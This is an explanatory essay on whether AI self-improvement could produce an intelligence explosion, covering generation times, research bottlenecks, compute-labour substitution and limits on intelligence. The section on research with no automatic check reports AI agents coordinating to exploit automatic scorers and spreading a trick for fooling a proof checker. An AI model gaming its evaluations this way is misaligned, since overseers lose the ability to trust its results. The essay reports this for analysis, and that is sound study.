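Improvement is continuous in the growth equation, but a laboratory has to finish designing, training and testing a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time, and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

Suppose p is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1. If A grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. If it instead increases by A² only once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A never becomes infinite in this case, because each step adds a finite amount and only a finite number of steps happen before any given date.

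*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a loop with separate steps reaches infinity in finite time only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that all of them together add up to a finite total.
- A must eventually pass every limit, although the individual gains do not have to get larger.

Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total grows without limit. If they are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, they add up to about 1.6 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed the same difference in a model of AI that speeds up its own computers.

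Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so they do the same amount of work in half the time, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

and computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year. In Jones's terms, Solomonoff assumed that λ is 1 and β is 0, so no effort is wasted and ideas never get harder to find. That makes p equal to 2.

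Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. Nothing changes for the first three and three-quarter years:

| Time in years | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

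With the minimum in place, speed doubles four times a year, so it grows 16-fold (2⁴) every year. Growth no longer accelerates, even though ideas are no harder to find than before. If the minimum were one month and each trip round the loop still doubled the speed, growth would settle at 4,096-fold a year.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main training of a language model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions within seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the agent capable, so the gains would soon run out. Eth and Davidson suggest that more efficient algorithms could keep shortening training runs. That would help for a while, but Ord expects training time to reach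 a minimum too.

He thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth would then speed up as AI took over the research and generation times fell. Once generation times reached their minimum, growth would continue at a much faster but steady rate until capability approached some upper limit.

The theorem is a good reason to distrust forecasts of literally infinite growth, but it is little help in predicting how much AI could improve in practice. A pair of Ord's examples shows this if, in both loops, A starts at 1 and the first generation takes one year. In the first loop, the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each trip multiplies A by 2^A. A never reaches infinity in finite time, but after four trips, in just over two years, it has 620 digits. In the second loop, the generation times shrink slightly faster,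 and each trip adds only 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on to A. A reaches infinity after about a century, but takes about 63 years to reach 100.

Superintelligence requires a large but finite improvement, so the first loop would be far more likely to produce it. Ord also warns that progress could be dangerously fast even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

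### How the choice of measure affects the result

The value of p depends on what A measures. A chess program that gains 100 rating points every year improves at a constant rate on the logarithmic rating scale, so p is 0. If A instead measures the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent, A grows exponentially and p is 1. Both scales are valid, so a claim that AI progress is accelerating means little without a stated scale.

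Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove a singularity, because when a quantity grows without limit, its logarithm does too. Other changes of scale can remove one. Suppose an AI system gets 99 per cent of its answers right, then 99.9, then 99.99. The average number of answers per mistake rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. If the system became perfect, this number would be infinite, while the percentage would reach 100.

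Ord thinks one popular measure of AI progress, METR's time horizon, has a similar problem. It measures the longest tasks a model can do reliably, based on how long they would take a skilled person. A model with an infinite time horizon could do tasks like those in the test without failing, however long they were, but it could still learn slowly, lack originality or be unable to do other kinds of work.

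Most estimates of r measure efficiency that is narrow in the same way, namely how much AI labour a given number of chips can supply. A singularity in efficiency would therefore mean unlimited labour from AI systems, not unlimited intelligence. Ord regards the efficiency models as a lower limit in one respect, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that today's methods would succeed at every kind of task even with unlimited computing power, since much recent progress depends on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

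Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at optimising AI while improving slowly at medicine or management. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a better way for AI to learn and so improve the broad capabilities too.

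### What measurements over a few years can show

We could measure recent progress perfectly and still not know whether growth will end in a singularity, because that depends on what happens at capability levels nobody has reached. Suppose p is 1.2 until A reaches 1,000 and 0.8 from then on. With the starting values in the first table, the loop would look explosive for more than three and a half years and then slow down. A loop that looks too weak to be explosive can also become stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

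Growth rates can also keep rising without leading to a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting value after a year, but it would never become infinite.

Real measurements are also imprecise. With k = 1 per year and A starting at 1, A reaches 2.65 after one year if p is 0.95 and 2.79 if p is 1.05, a difference of about 5 per cent. Published estimates of how fast AI efficiency grows differ by far more than that. Yet after ten years A is about 3,300 in the first case and about a million in the second, and after 20 years it is infinite in the second.

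Measurements can still change the estimated odds, and a rising trend is informative even while r is below 1. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and later training on tasks with checkable answers. If those times stopped falling, one source of acceleration would have run out.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, since outsiders have no data on how much goes to the AI systems. Companies could also randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power, then compare the results. That would be expensive, so they propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

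## Bottlenecks in AI research

AI researchers think of ideas, write code, run experiments and judge the results, and AI does not help equally with all of these. A bottleneck is a necessary stage or input that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the pace of the whole. Models of self-improvement often leave out bottlenecks because they represent research as a single activity that AI speeds up.

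### Amdahl's law

Suppose researchers spend 90 days of a 100-day project thinking and writing code, and the other 10 waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. If AI does the thinking and coding 100 times as fast, the 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the project still takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times as fast as before. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the experiments would still take 10 days, so the project could be at most 10 times as fast.

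The general formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (b + (1 − b)/s)

Here b is the share of the original time spent on the slow stage, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes.

| Everything else is faster by | Slow stage took 10% of the time | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 19.6 | 91 |
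| Any amount | Below 10 | Below 20 | Below 100 |

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical blog post, argues that when 95 per cent of a process is automated, the remaining 5 per cent can still set the pace, whether it consists of taste, creativity or bureaucracy. That is right, but Amdahl's law would still allow research to speed up by a factor of up to 20, enough to fit two decades of work into a year. Research could not accelerate beyond that limit unless the slow stage also sped up.

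The law also shows why a bottleneck attracts attention. Before AI, halving the wait for experiments would have saved 5 days out of 100. With AI, the experiments take up 92 per cent of the project, so halving the wait makes the whole project nearly twice as fast.

AI models themselves can have bottlenecks of this kind. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them 1,000 times as efficient but cannot improve the other, the total computing power needed falls by just under half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt", and think AI is very likely to cause some. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run on less computing power, and to help less with designing new kinds of model. Some improvements also have a low limit.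 For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

### Labour and computing power

Running experiments is the obvious candidate for the bottleneck in AI research, because experiments need chips. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, describes a hypothetical company whose human-level AI systems do the work of 100 times as many researchers. These systems would produce far more ideas than the company had chips to test.

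Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of experimenting, but researchers may be able to replace some experiments with thought, by designing them more carefully or dropping unpromising ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company minimising its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per worker. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With complements, such as taxis and drivers, having more of one is of little use without more of the other.

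Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put σ into a standard production function, a formula for how much useful research the two inputs produce together:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is the effective research effort.
- K is the computing power for experiments.
- L is the labour, from people or AI systems.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1.

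If σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). Amdahl's law is the special case in which σ is 0.5 and γ is the share of time spent on the slow stage.

The next table shows how research effort changes when labour grows but computing power does not. F starts at 1, and γ is 0.5.

| Labour multiplied by | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Borderline (σ = 1) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
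| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Any amount | Below 2 | No limit | No limit |

Research effort replaces the number of researchers in Jones's equation. With a λ of 0.6 to allow for duplicated work, a thousandfold increase in labour immediately makes progress about 29 times as fast if σ is 2, but only 1.5 times as fast if σ is 0.5.

The value of σ also determines whether a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies: returns to research, r, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must be higher, because only part of the research effort grows. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

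However, the ceiling may be very high. With γ at 0.5, research effort can at most double if σ is 0.5, but it can grow up to 512-fold if σ is 0.9. Showing that labour and computing power are complements therefore does not rule out a rapid transition to superintelligence.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They collected data on staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the computing power behind published models. They then measured how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

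Their two versions of the model gave opposite answers. When they used raw computing power as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

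The disagreement arises because the price of raw computing power fell while the price of a full-sized experiment rose. For example, if computing power becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before. If raw computing power is what matters, companies bought more of it as it got cheaper, as one would expect of a substitute for labour. If full-sized experiments are what matter, companies kept paying for them even as their price rose faster than wages, which suggests that the companies could not do without them.

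Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant, so the second version has to estimate how companies adjusted a quantity that never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that its result could be "badly wrong". In the first version, calculating the price of computing differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the dividing line.

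The evidence had not improved by September 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive. They want companies to run randomised experiments that vary the amount of human labour. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead.

Even if researchers could find better algorithms without more chips, they might need more chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithms save more computing in large models than in small ones. As an extreme case, they describe a model in which capability equals the amount of training computing multiplied by either that amount or the quality of the algorithm, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect without more chips.

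### Research with no automatic check

Somebody or something also has to judge the results, and a computer cannot easily tell whether a research question is worth asking or whether a new model has good judgement. Genewein and colleagues call this difficulty the Evaluation Problem. Nobody yet knows how to design the necessary tests, which must keep up with the models, measure general ability, and still work once the models surpass the people who wrote the tests.

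Weak tests can hold back AI research. Suppose one idea in 1,000 would improve the next model, and a cheap test passes every good idea but also 1 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 ideas, 10 good ones and about 100 bad ones will pass, and a company needs expensive experiments to tell them apart. Ten times as many ideas would require ten times as many experiments. If one idea in 100 were good, or if the test passed only 0.1 per cent of the bad ideas, about half of the ideas that passed would be good. Better researchers can therefore make up for a poor test in a way that more researchers of the same quality cannot.

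Models can also learn to exploit a test's flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe recent incidents in which groups of AI agents had a goal, an automatic scorer and a lot of computing power. When the usual approaches failed, the agents often began to coordinate and look for solutions that the scorer's designers had not anticipated. Genewein and colleagues do not regard these incidents as isolated bugs. Measuring general ability requires a large, complicated system of tests, and errors can occur in many parts of it.

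Several remedies are possible. AI systems could write the tests, for example with one model setting problems for another, or compete with each other so that their opponents improve as they do. Developers could also judge models by their contribution to an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. Such contributions are harder to fake, but they are rare, so feedback would be slow. Other AI systems could also watch for cheating. Some agents did this at the simulated mathematics conference, where they objected to a trick for fooling the proof checker that was spreading. The researchers who ran the conference think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or alert the experimenters.

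These remedies increase the amount of testing more than they improve its reliability. If people cannot tell whether a test of superhuman research is sound, they will also struggle to judge a test that an AI wrote. The problem is less serious for parts of AI research with a clear measure of success, such as reducing the cost of training a model to a given score.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which should show whether the gap lasts or closes within a few model generations.

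### From code to finished software

Software development offers data on what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a longer process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured coding activity in commits, which are saved changes to the code. Commits rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

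The increase was much smaller by the end of the process. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of projects rose by 50 per cent, but the number of releases rose by only 30 per cent. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

The researchers attribute this to the stages that still depend on people, which hold back the rest. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which makes them strong complements. With this elasticity and equal weights in the production function above, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 per cent.

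Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, identify code review as one such stage. In data from 718 firms, AI agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer. Reviewers made more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

The gap between 180 and 30 per cent may exaggerate the bottleneck, because a commit has no fixed size and developers who use AI may save smaller changes more often. The figures for app use are also a poor guide to AI research, because the public has limited time for new apps, while an AI company can use its own improvements immediately. Reviewing code is mental work, so better AI could take over more of it, but cleverer reviewers would not remove the wait for a training run to finish.

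### Data, money and politics

Genewein and colleagues discuss several other frictions and name something that could counteract each one. They leave open which would stop progress and which would only slow it down.

One bottleneck is a shortage of data. The amount of training data models need grows faster than the stock of human-written text, and models that train naively on their own output stop improving or get worse. Simulations, conversations with users and the best of a model's own answers can make up for some of the shortage. Picking the best answers requires a reliable test, so the data shortage is partly another form of the Evaluation Problem.

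Larger models also need more money, chips and electricity, and moving data between chips can take up much of their running time. Revenue from AI and more efficient algorithms could support further growth, but companies have to order chips before they know how much revenue they will have. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that a company would go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold. Money is less of a bottleneck if progress comes mainly from better algorithms.

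Today's approach might also be unable to reach AGI. Large neural networks still hallucinate, judge their own uncertainty poorly, and follow malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Genewein and colleagues note that newer models do somewhat better, and that AI systems short of AGI could help researchers find a different approach. But if these weaknesses turn out to be fundamental, they would delay AGI and leave open what happens after it.

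Research also gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI labour can grow much faster than human labour. A company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones, while the chip industry took decades to increase its research labour by a similar factor. But the extra AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments, which tend to get larger. In the production function with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, increasing only labour by a factor of 20 produces less than twice as much research.

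People may also slow AI down on purpose, for example after an accident or because of job losses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Competition between companies and between countries discourages slowing down, since whoever does so alone risks falling behind. Growth equations cannot predict which of these pressures will be stronger.

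### Finding ways round a bottleneck

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They now place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who assume existing institutions won't change.

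Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They start from this bottleneck, where many people stop, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing or whether regulators could work differently.

Delays in testing and adoption mostly limit the effects of AI, not its abilities. A machine could far surpass every medical researcher while the drugs it designed were still in trials. Slow adoption could hold back its abilities only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for chips and the experience that developers gain from customers.

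People who expect faster change reply that capable systems will find ways around bottlenecks. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Indian drug companies, which in the 1990s got around the obstacles of Western research and development by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. But it adds that this took years of trial and error and dealing with regulators. An AI company changing its own experiments has fewer people to persuade, so the precedent is a better guide to the wider economy than to AI research.

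Within AI research, the most promising way to get around limited computing power is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict how a large model will behave from one a thousandth of its size, they can run 1,000 useful experiments with the computing power needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu assume this ability stays constant. If AI made equally good predictions from models a ten-thousandth of the size, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* concedes that superhuman researchers might manage something like this. However, the method would miss any improvement that appears only in large models, and evidence about recent algorithms suggests that some of the most valuable improvements do.

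AI can also shrink a bottleneck by taking over the work that causes it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. However, the share of such tasks falls as AI becomes more capable. Under Amdahl's law, if that share halves from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 and then to 40. More copies of the same AI could not achieve this, because they could not do those tasks either. The model covers only the replacement of human thought, not the computing power that experiments need.

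## Upper limits on intelligence and on what it can achieve

AI's improvement will level off at some point. There may be a limit to how well any system can learn and reason. There may also be a limit to what intelligence can achieve, because some tasks leave a more intelligent system little to gain. For example, even a perfect reasoner can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses. Either limit could prevent superintelligence only if people are already close to it.

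### Chollet's ball

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles, thinks people are fairly close to the ceiling on intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. *Chollet General Intelligence Test*, an online explanation of the paper, points out that if two systems do equally well at a task, the one that started with less knowledge counts as more intelligent.

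In posts from March 2026, which the economics blog Noahpinion quotes, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning it has a maximum. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

If the best possible learner needs 10 examples to pick up a skill, a learner that needs 1,000 could become 100 times as efficient, but one that needs 12 could become only 1.2 times as efficient. Chollet thinks clever people are more like the second learner. He accepts that machines will have faster processing, more working memory and perfect recall, but says people can get most of these advantages from tools.

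Nobody has measured how far human intelligence is from the maximum possible. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* cites human scores of about 85 per cent on ARC, well above those of the AI systems of the time, but this shows only that those systems were inefficient. Measuring the distance to the maximum would require comparing people with an ideal learner such as AIXI. Nobody can run AIXI, so there is no way to count the examples it would need.

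Towell accepts that people learn well from few examples, but only for problems that break into small parts. People can consider about seven things at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is protein folding, where thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool that people built, but if the tool finds the pattern, the efficiency of the human brain no longer limits what can be found.

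Noahpinion suggests that parts of nature may follow "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Human language may be an example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules of language with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding such rules. If there are many cloud laws, machines could achieve much more than any group of people with notebooks and calculators.

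Small gains can also have large effects. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will almost never complete a 1,000-step task without a mistake, but one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will do so 37 per cent of the time. In Chollet's comparison of intelligence to the roundness of a ball, this improvement makes the ball less than 1 per cent rounder.

Efficiency gains can also compound, as long as efficiency is far from its maximum. Fifty successive improvements of 5 per cent make a system about 11 times as efficient. According to Genewein and colleagues, most of the past decade's improvement in AI algorithms came from many small changes that built on each other. These gains reduced the computing power a system needs. Chollet's ratio does not measure computing power, so such gains could continue even if the ratio stopped improving.

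*Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* argues that intelligence grows slowly with compute and data rather than reaching a fixed maximum. It estimates that the range of human IQ, about 90 points from very low to very high, corresponds to roughly a hundredfold difference in effective training compute. Each tenfold increase would then add about 45 points. Going from an IQ of 100 to 3,000, a figure some online writers mention, would take about 10⁶⁴ times as much compute, which may be physically impossible.

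That is a good argument against an IQ of 3,000, but it does little to rule out superintelligence. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same formula adds 450 points in ten years. A score of 550 would be well above the human level, although it is unclear what it would mean, because IQ tests rank people against other people.

### Limits from physics, logic and mathematics

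Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They list six kinds of fundamental limit:

| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light, and unlimited speed or memory in a finite machine | Computers far more powerful than today's |
| Real time | Instant results from experiments that nobody can simulate accurately, such as those on living things | Choosing better experiments |
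| Handling matter | Objects that break physical laws, and building anything instantly or without energy | New materials and machines |
| Missing information | Certainty about things that nobody can measure precisely | Better guesses from the same data |
| Computational complexity | Fast, exact answers to every case of some problems | Good approximate answers |
| Logic | A method that settles every mathematical question | Answers to a great many particular questions |

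The physical limits are far away. For example, Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, reports that a computer at this limit could do between 10²² and 10²³ operations a second using as much power as the brain. Estimates for the brain based on neuron-by-neuron models range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷. On those figures, physics would allow at least 100,000 times as much computing for the same energy. But other estimates for the brain are much higher, because nobody knows how much detail a model would need.

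The speed of light is a more practical limit. A signal takes at least a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, so a mind spread across several continents could not think as a single, very fast unit. It could still work as a group of fast minds that exchange messages.

Limits from logic apply to people as well. People are no better than programs at the halting problem, the impossible task of telling whether any given program will finish, so this limit doesn't narrow the gap between people and machines. Genewein and colleagues add that these limits rarely settle practical questions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

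### A supposed limit that was false

Limits from computational complexity need more care because many are unproven. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions that each involve three yes-or-no choices, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away", and the task is to find out whether any set of choices meets every condition.

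With *n* yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Researchers had found algorithms that reduced the exponent to a fraction of *n*, and the exponential time hypothesis was that no algorithm could get below a certain fixed fraction. Computer scientists assumed this hypothesis, or a stronger version, to argue that many other problems were hard.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues list the two results as candidate refutations, but Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), describes an algorithm whose running time has an exponent smaller than any fixed fraction of *n* once *n* is large enough.

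For example, if one hypothetical algorithm has an exponent of *n*/10 and another has √*n*, both take 2¹⁰ steps when *n* is 100. When *n* is 10,000, the first takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and the second takes 2¹⁰⁰. The second is vastly faster, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps are still far too many for any existing computer.

The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, meaning whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think they can't. Even if they are right, this limit applies to exact answers in the worst case. For example, a delivery company loses little if its route is 1 per cent longer than the shortest one.

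Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve the halting problem, so no future AI will overturn that limit. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, is still a conjecture. Much of the evidence for it is that researchers have tried for decades to find such an algorithm and failed. Limits that rest on this kind of evidence are less certain, because a more intelligent system might succeed where humans have failed.

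### Chaos and prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every day. Each extra day of useful forecast requires initial measurements that are twice as precise, so ten extra days require about a thousand times the precision (2¹⁰). If measuring temperatures to a hundredth of a degree gives a ten-day forecast, a twenty-day forecast needs measurements to a hundred-thousandth of a degree.

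More intelligence doesn't remove this problem. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that it puts a low ceiling on some skills for any mind. For forecasts more than about ten days ahead, detailed weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages for the place in question. Better measurements help only up to a point, because quantum physics makes some uncertainty at the scale of atoms unavoidable.

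The path of a ball in a pinball machine quickly becomes unpredictable. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom has become more than two centimetres, about the size of a bumper.

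Chaos may also make human brains unpredictable. AI Impacts says that chaos in networks of neurons typically takes hold in less than a second, so where a brain is chaotic, even an extremely accurate copy would soon behave differently from the original. A superintelligence might therefore be unable to manipulate people by testing every sentence on a simulation of them. It could still learn how people usually react, as advertisers do.

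Critics reply that an agent can often control a system that it can't predict. Skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that brings it back, so they rarely need to predict 12 bounces. A comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* adds that speed can make up for poor prediction. For example, control systems that are fast but not especially clever keep the extremely chaotic plasma in fusion reactors in place.

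A forecaster who wants to know the temperature in 20 days needs almost impossible precision, but somebody who could nudge the weather every morning would need only a one-day forecast each time. That would require enough power to nudge it. An AI can adjust the magnets of a fusion reactor thousands of times a second, but it has no comparable way to steer a hurricane or an economy.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects to the argument from chaos on the grounds that if unpredictable systems made planning useless, people couldn't plan either. A defender of the argument has to say that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world and that only chaos is left. That is hard to believe while science is still making progress, though nobody knows how much remains to be found. Heninger and Johnson make the narrower claim that a superintelligence could not recover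 the information that chaos destroys. They agree that it might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed.

### Room above the best humans

A task may leave little room to improve on human performance because it is so easy that people already do it perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well, like predicting a long series of pinball bounces. Chess and Go are in between, and machines have far exceeded human performance in both.

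AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800 and the highest human rating ever at 2,882. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558. If the two rating lists are comparable, the 676-point gap implies odds of about 49 to 1 in the program's favor against the highest-rated human.

Progress in computer chess did not slow at the human level. Programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, when they passed the human record, a gain of 43 points a year. They rose another 656 points by 2020, or 47 a year. The early ratings are unreliable, but a ceiling near the human level would have produced a clear slowdown. Chess skill must have a ceiling, because chess is a finite game with a perfect strategy, but AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound.

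AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that a new version in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. People had studied Go for thousands of years and clearly still had a lot left to learn about it.

Grace's study is part of an AI Impacts series on how long AI took to cross the human range. The series also includes *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) and studies of draughts and image recognition, which AI Impacts summarises on its website.

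| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any human | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Better than any human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 21 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

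These results count against the idea that the human range is so narrow that AI must pass through it almost at once. In four of the five tasks, AI took decades to cross it. But human engineers did the research, for most of that time on computers much slower than today's, so the figures are weak evidence of how long a crossing would take if AI did the research.

A large enough advantage in other resources can outweigh greater intelligence. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Another commenter replies that people are giving AI systems as many such advantages as they can.

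### Forecasting human events

Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage that Noahpinion quotes, argue that forecasts of elections, wars and markets have a high "irreducible error", and that people are already near the limit of accuracy. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events.

Irreducible error makes even excellent forecasters look similar. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know. One common score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and gets an average score of 0.21, while someone who says 60 per cent does only slightly worse, with 0.22.

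By 2026, AI had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. Researchers usually compare it with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test. The system did worse than prediction markets on a harder set of questions. But averaging its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so its forecasts must have contained information that traders had missed.

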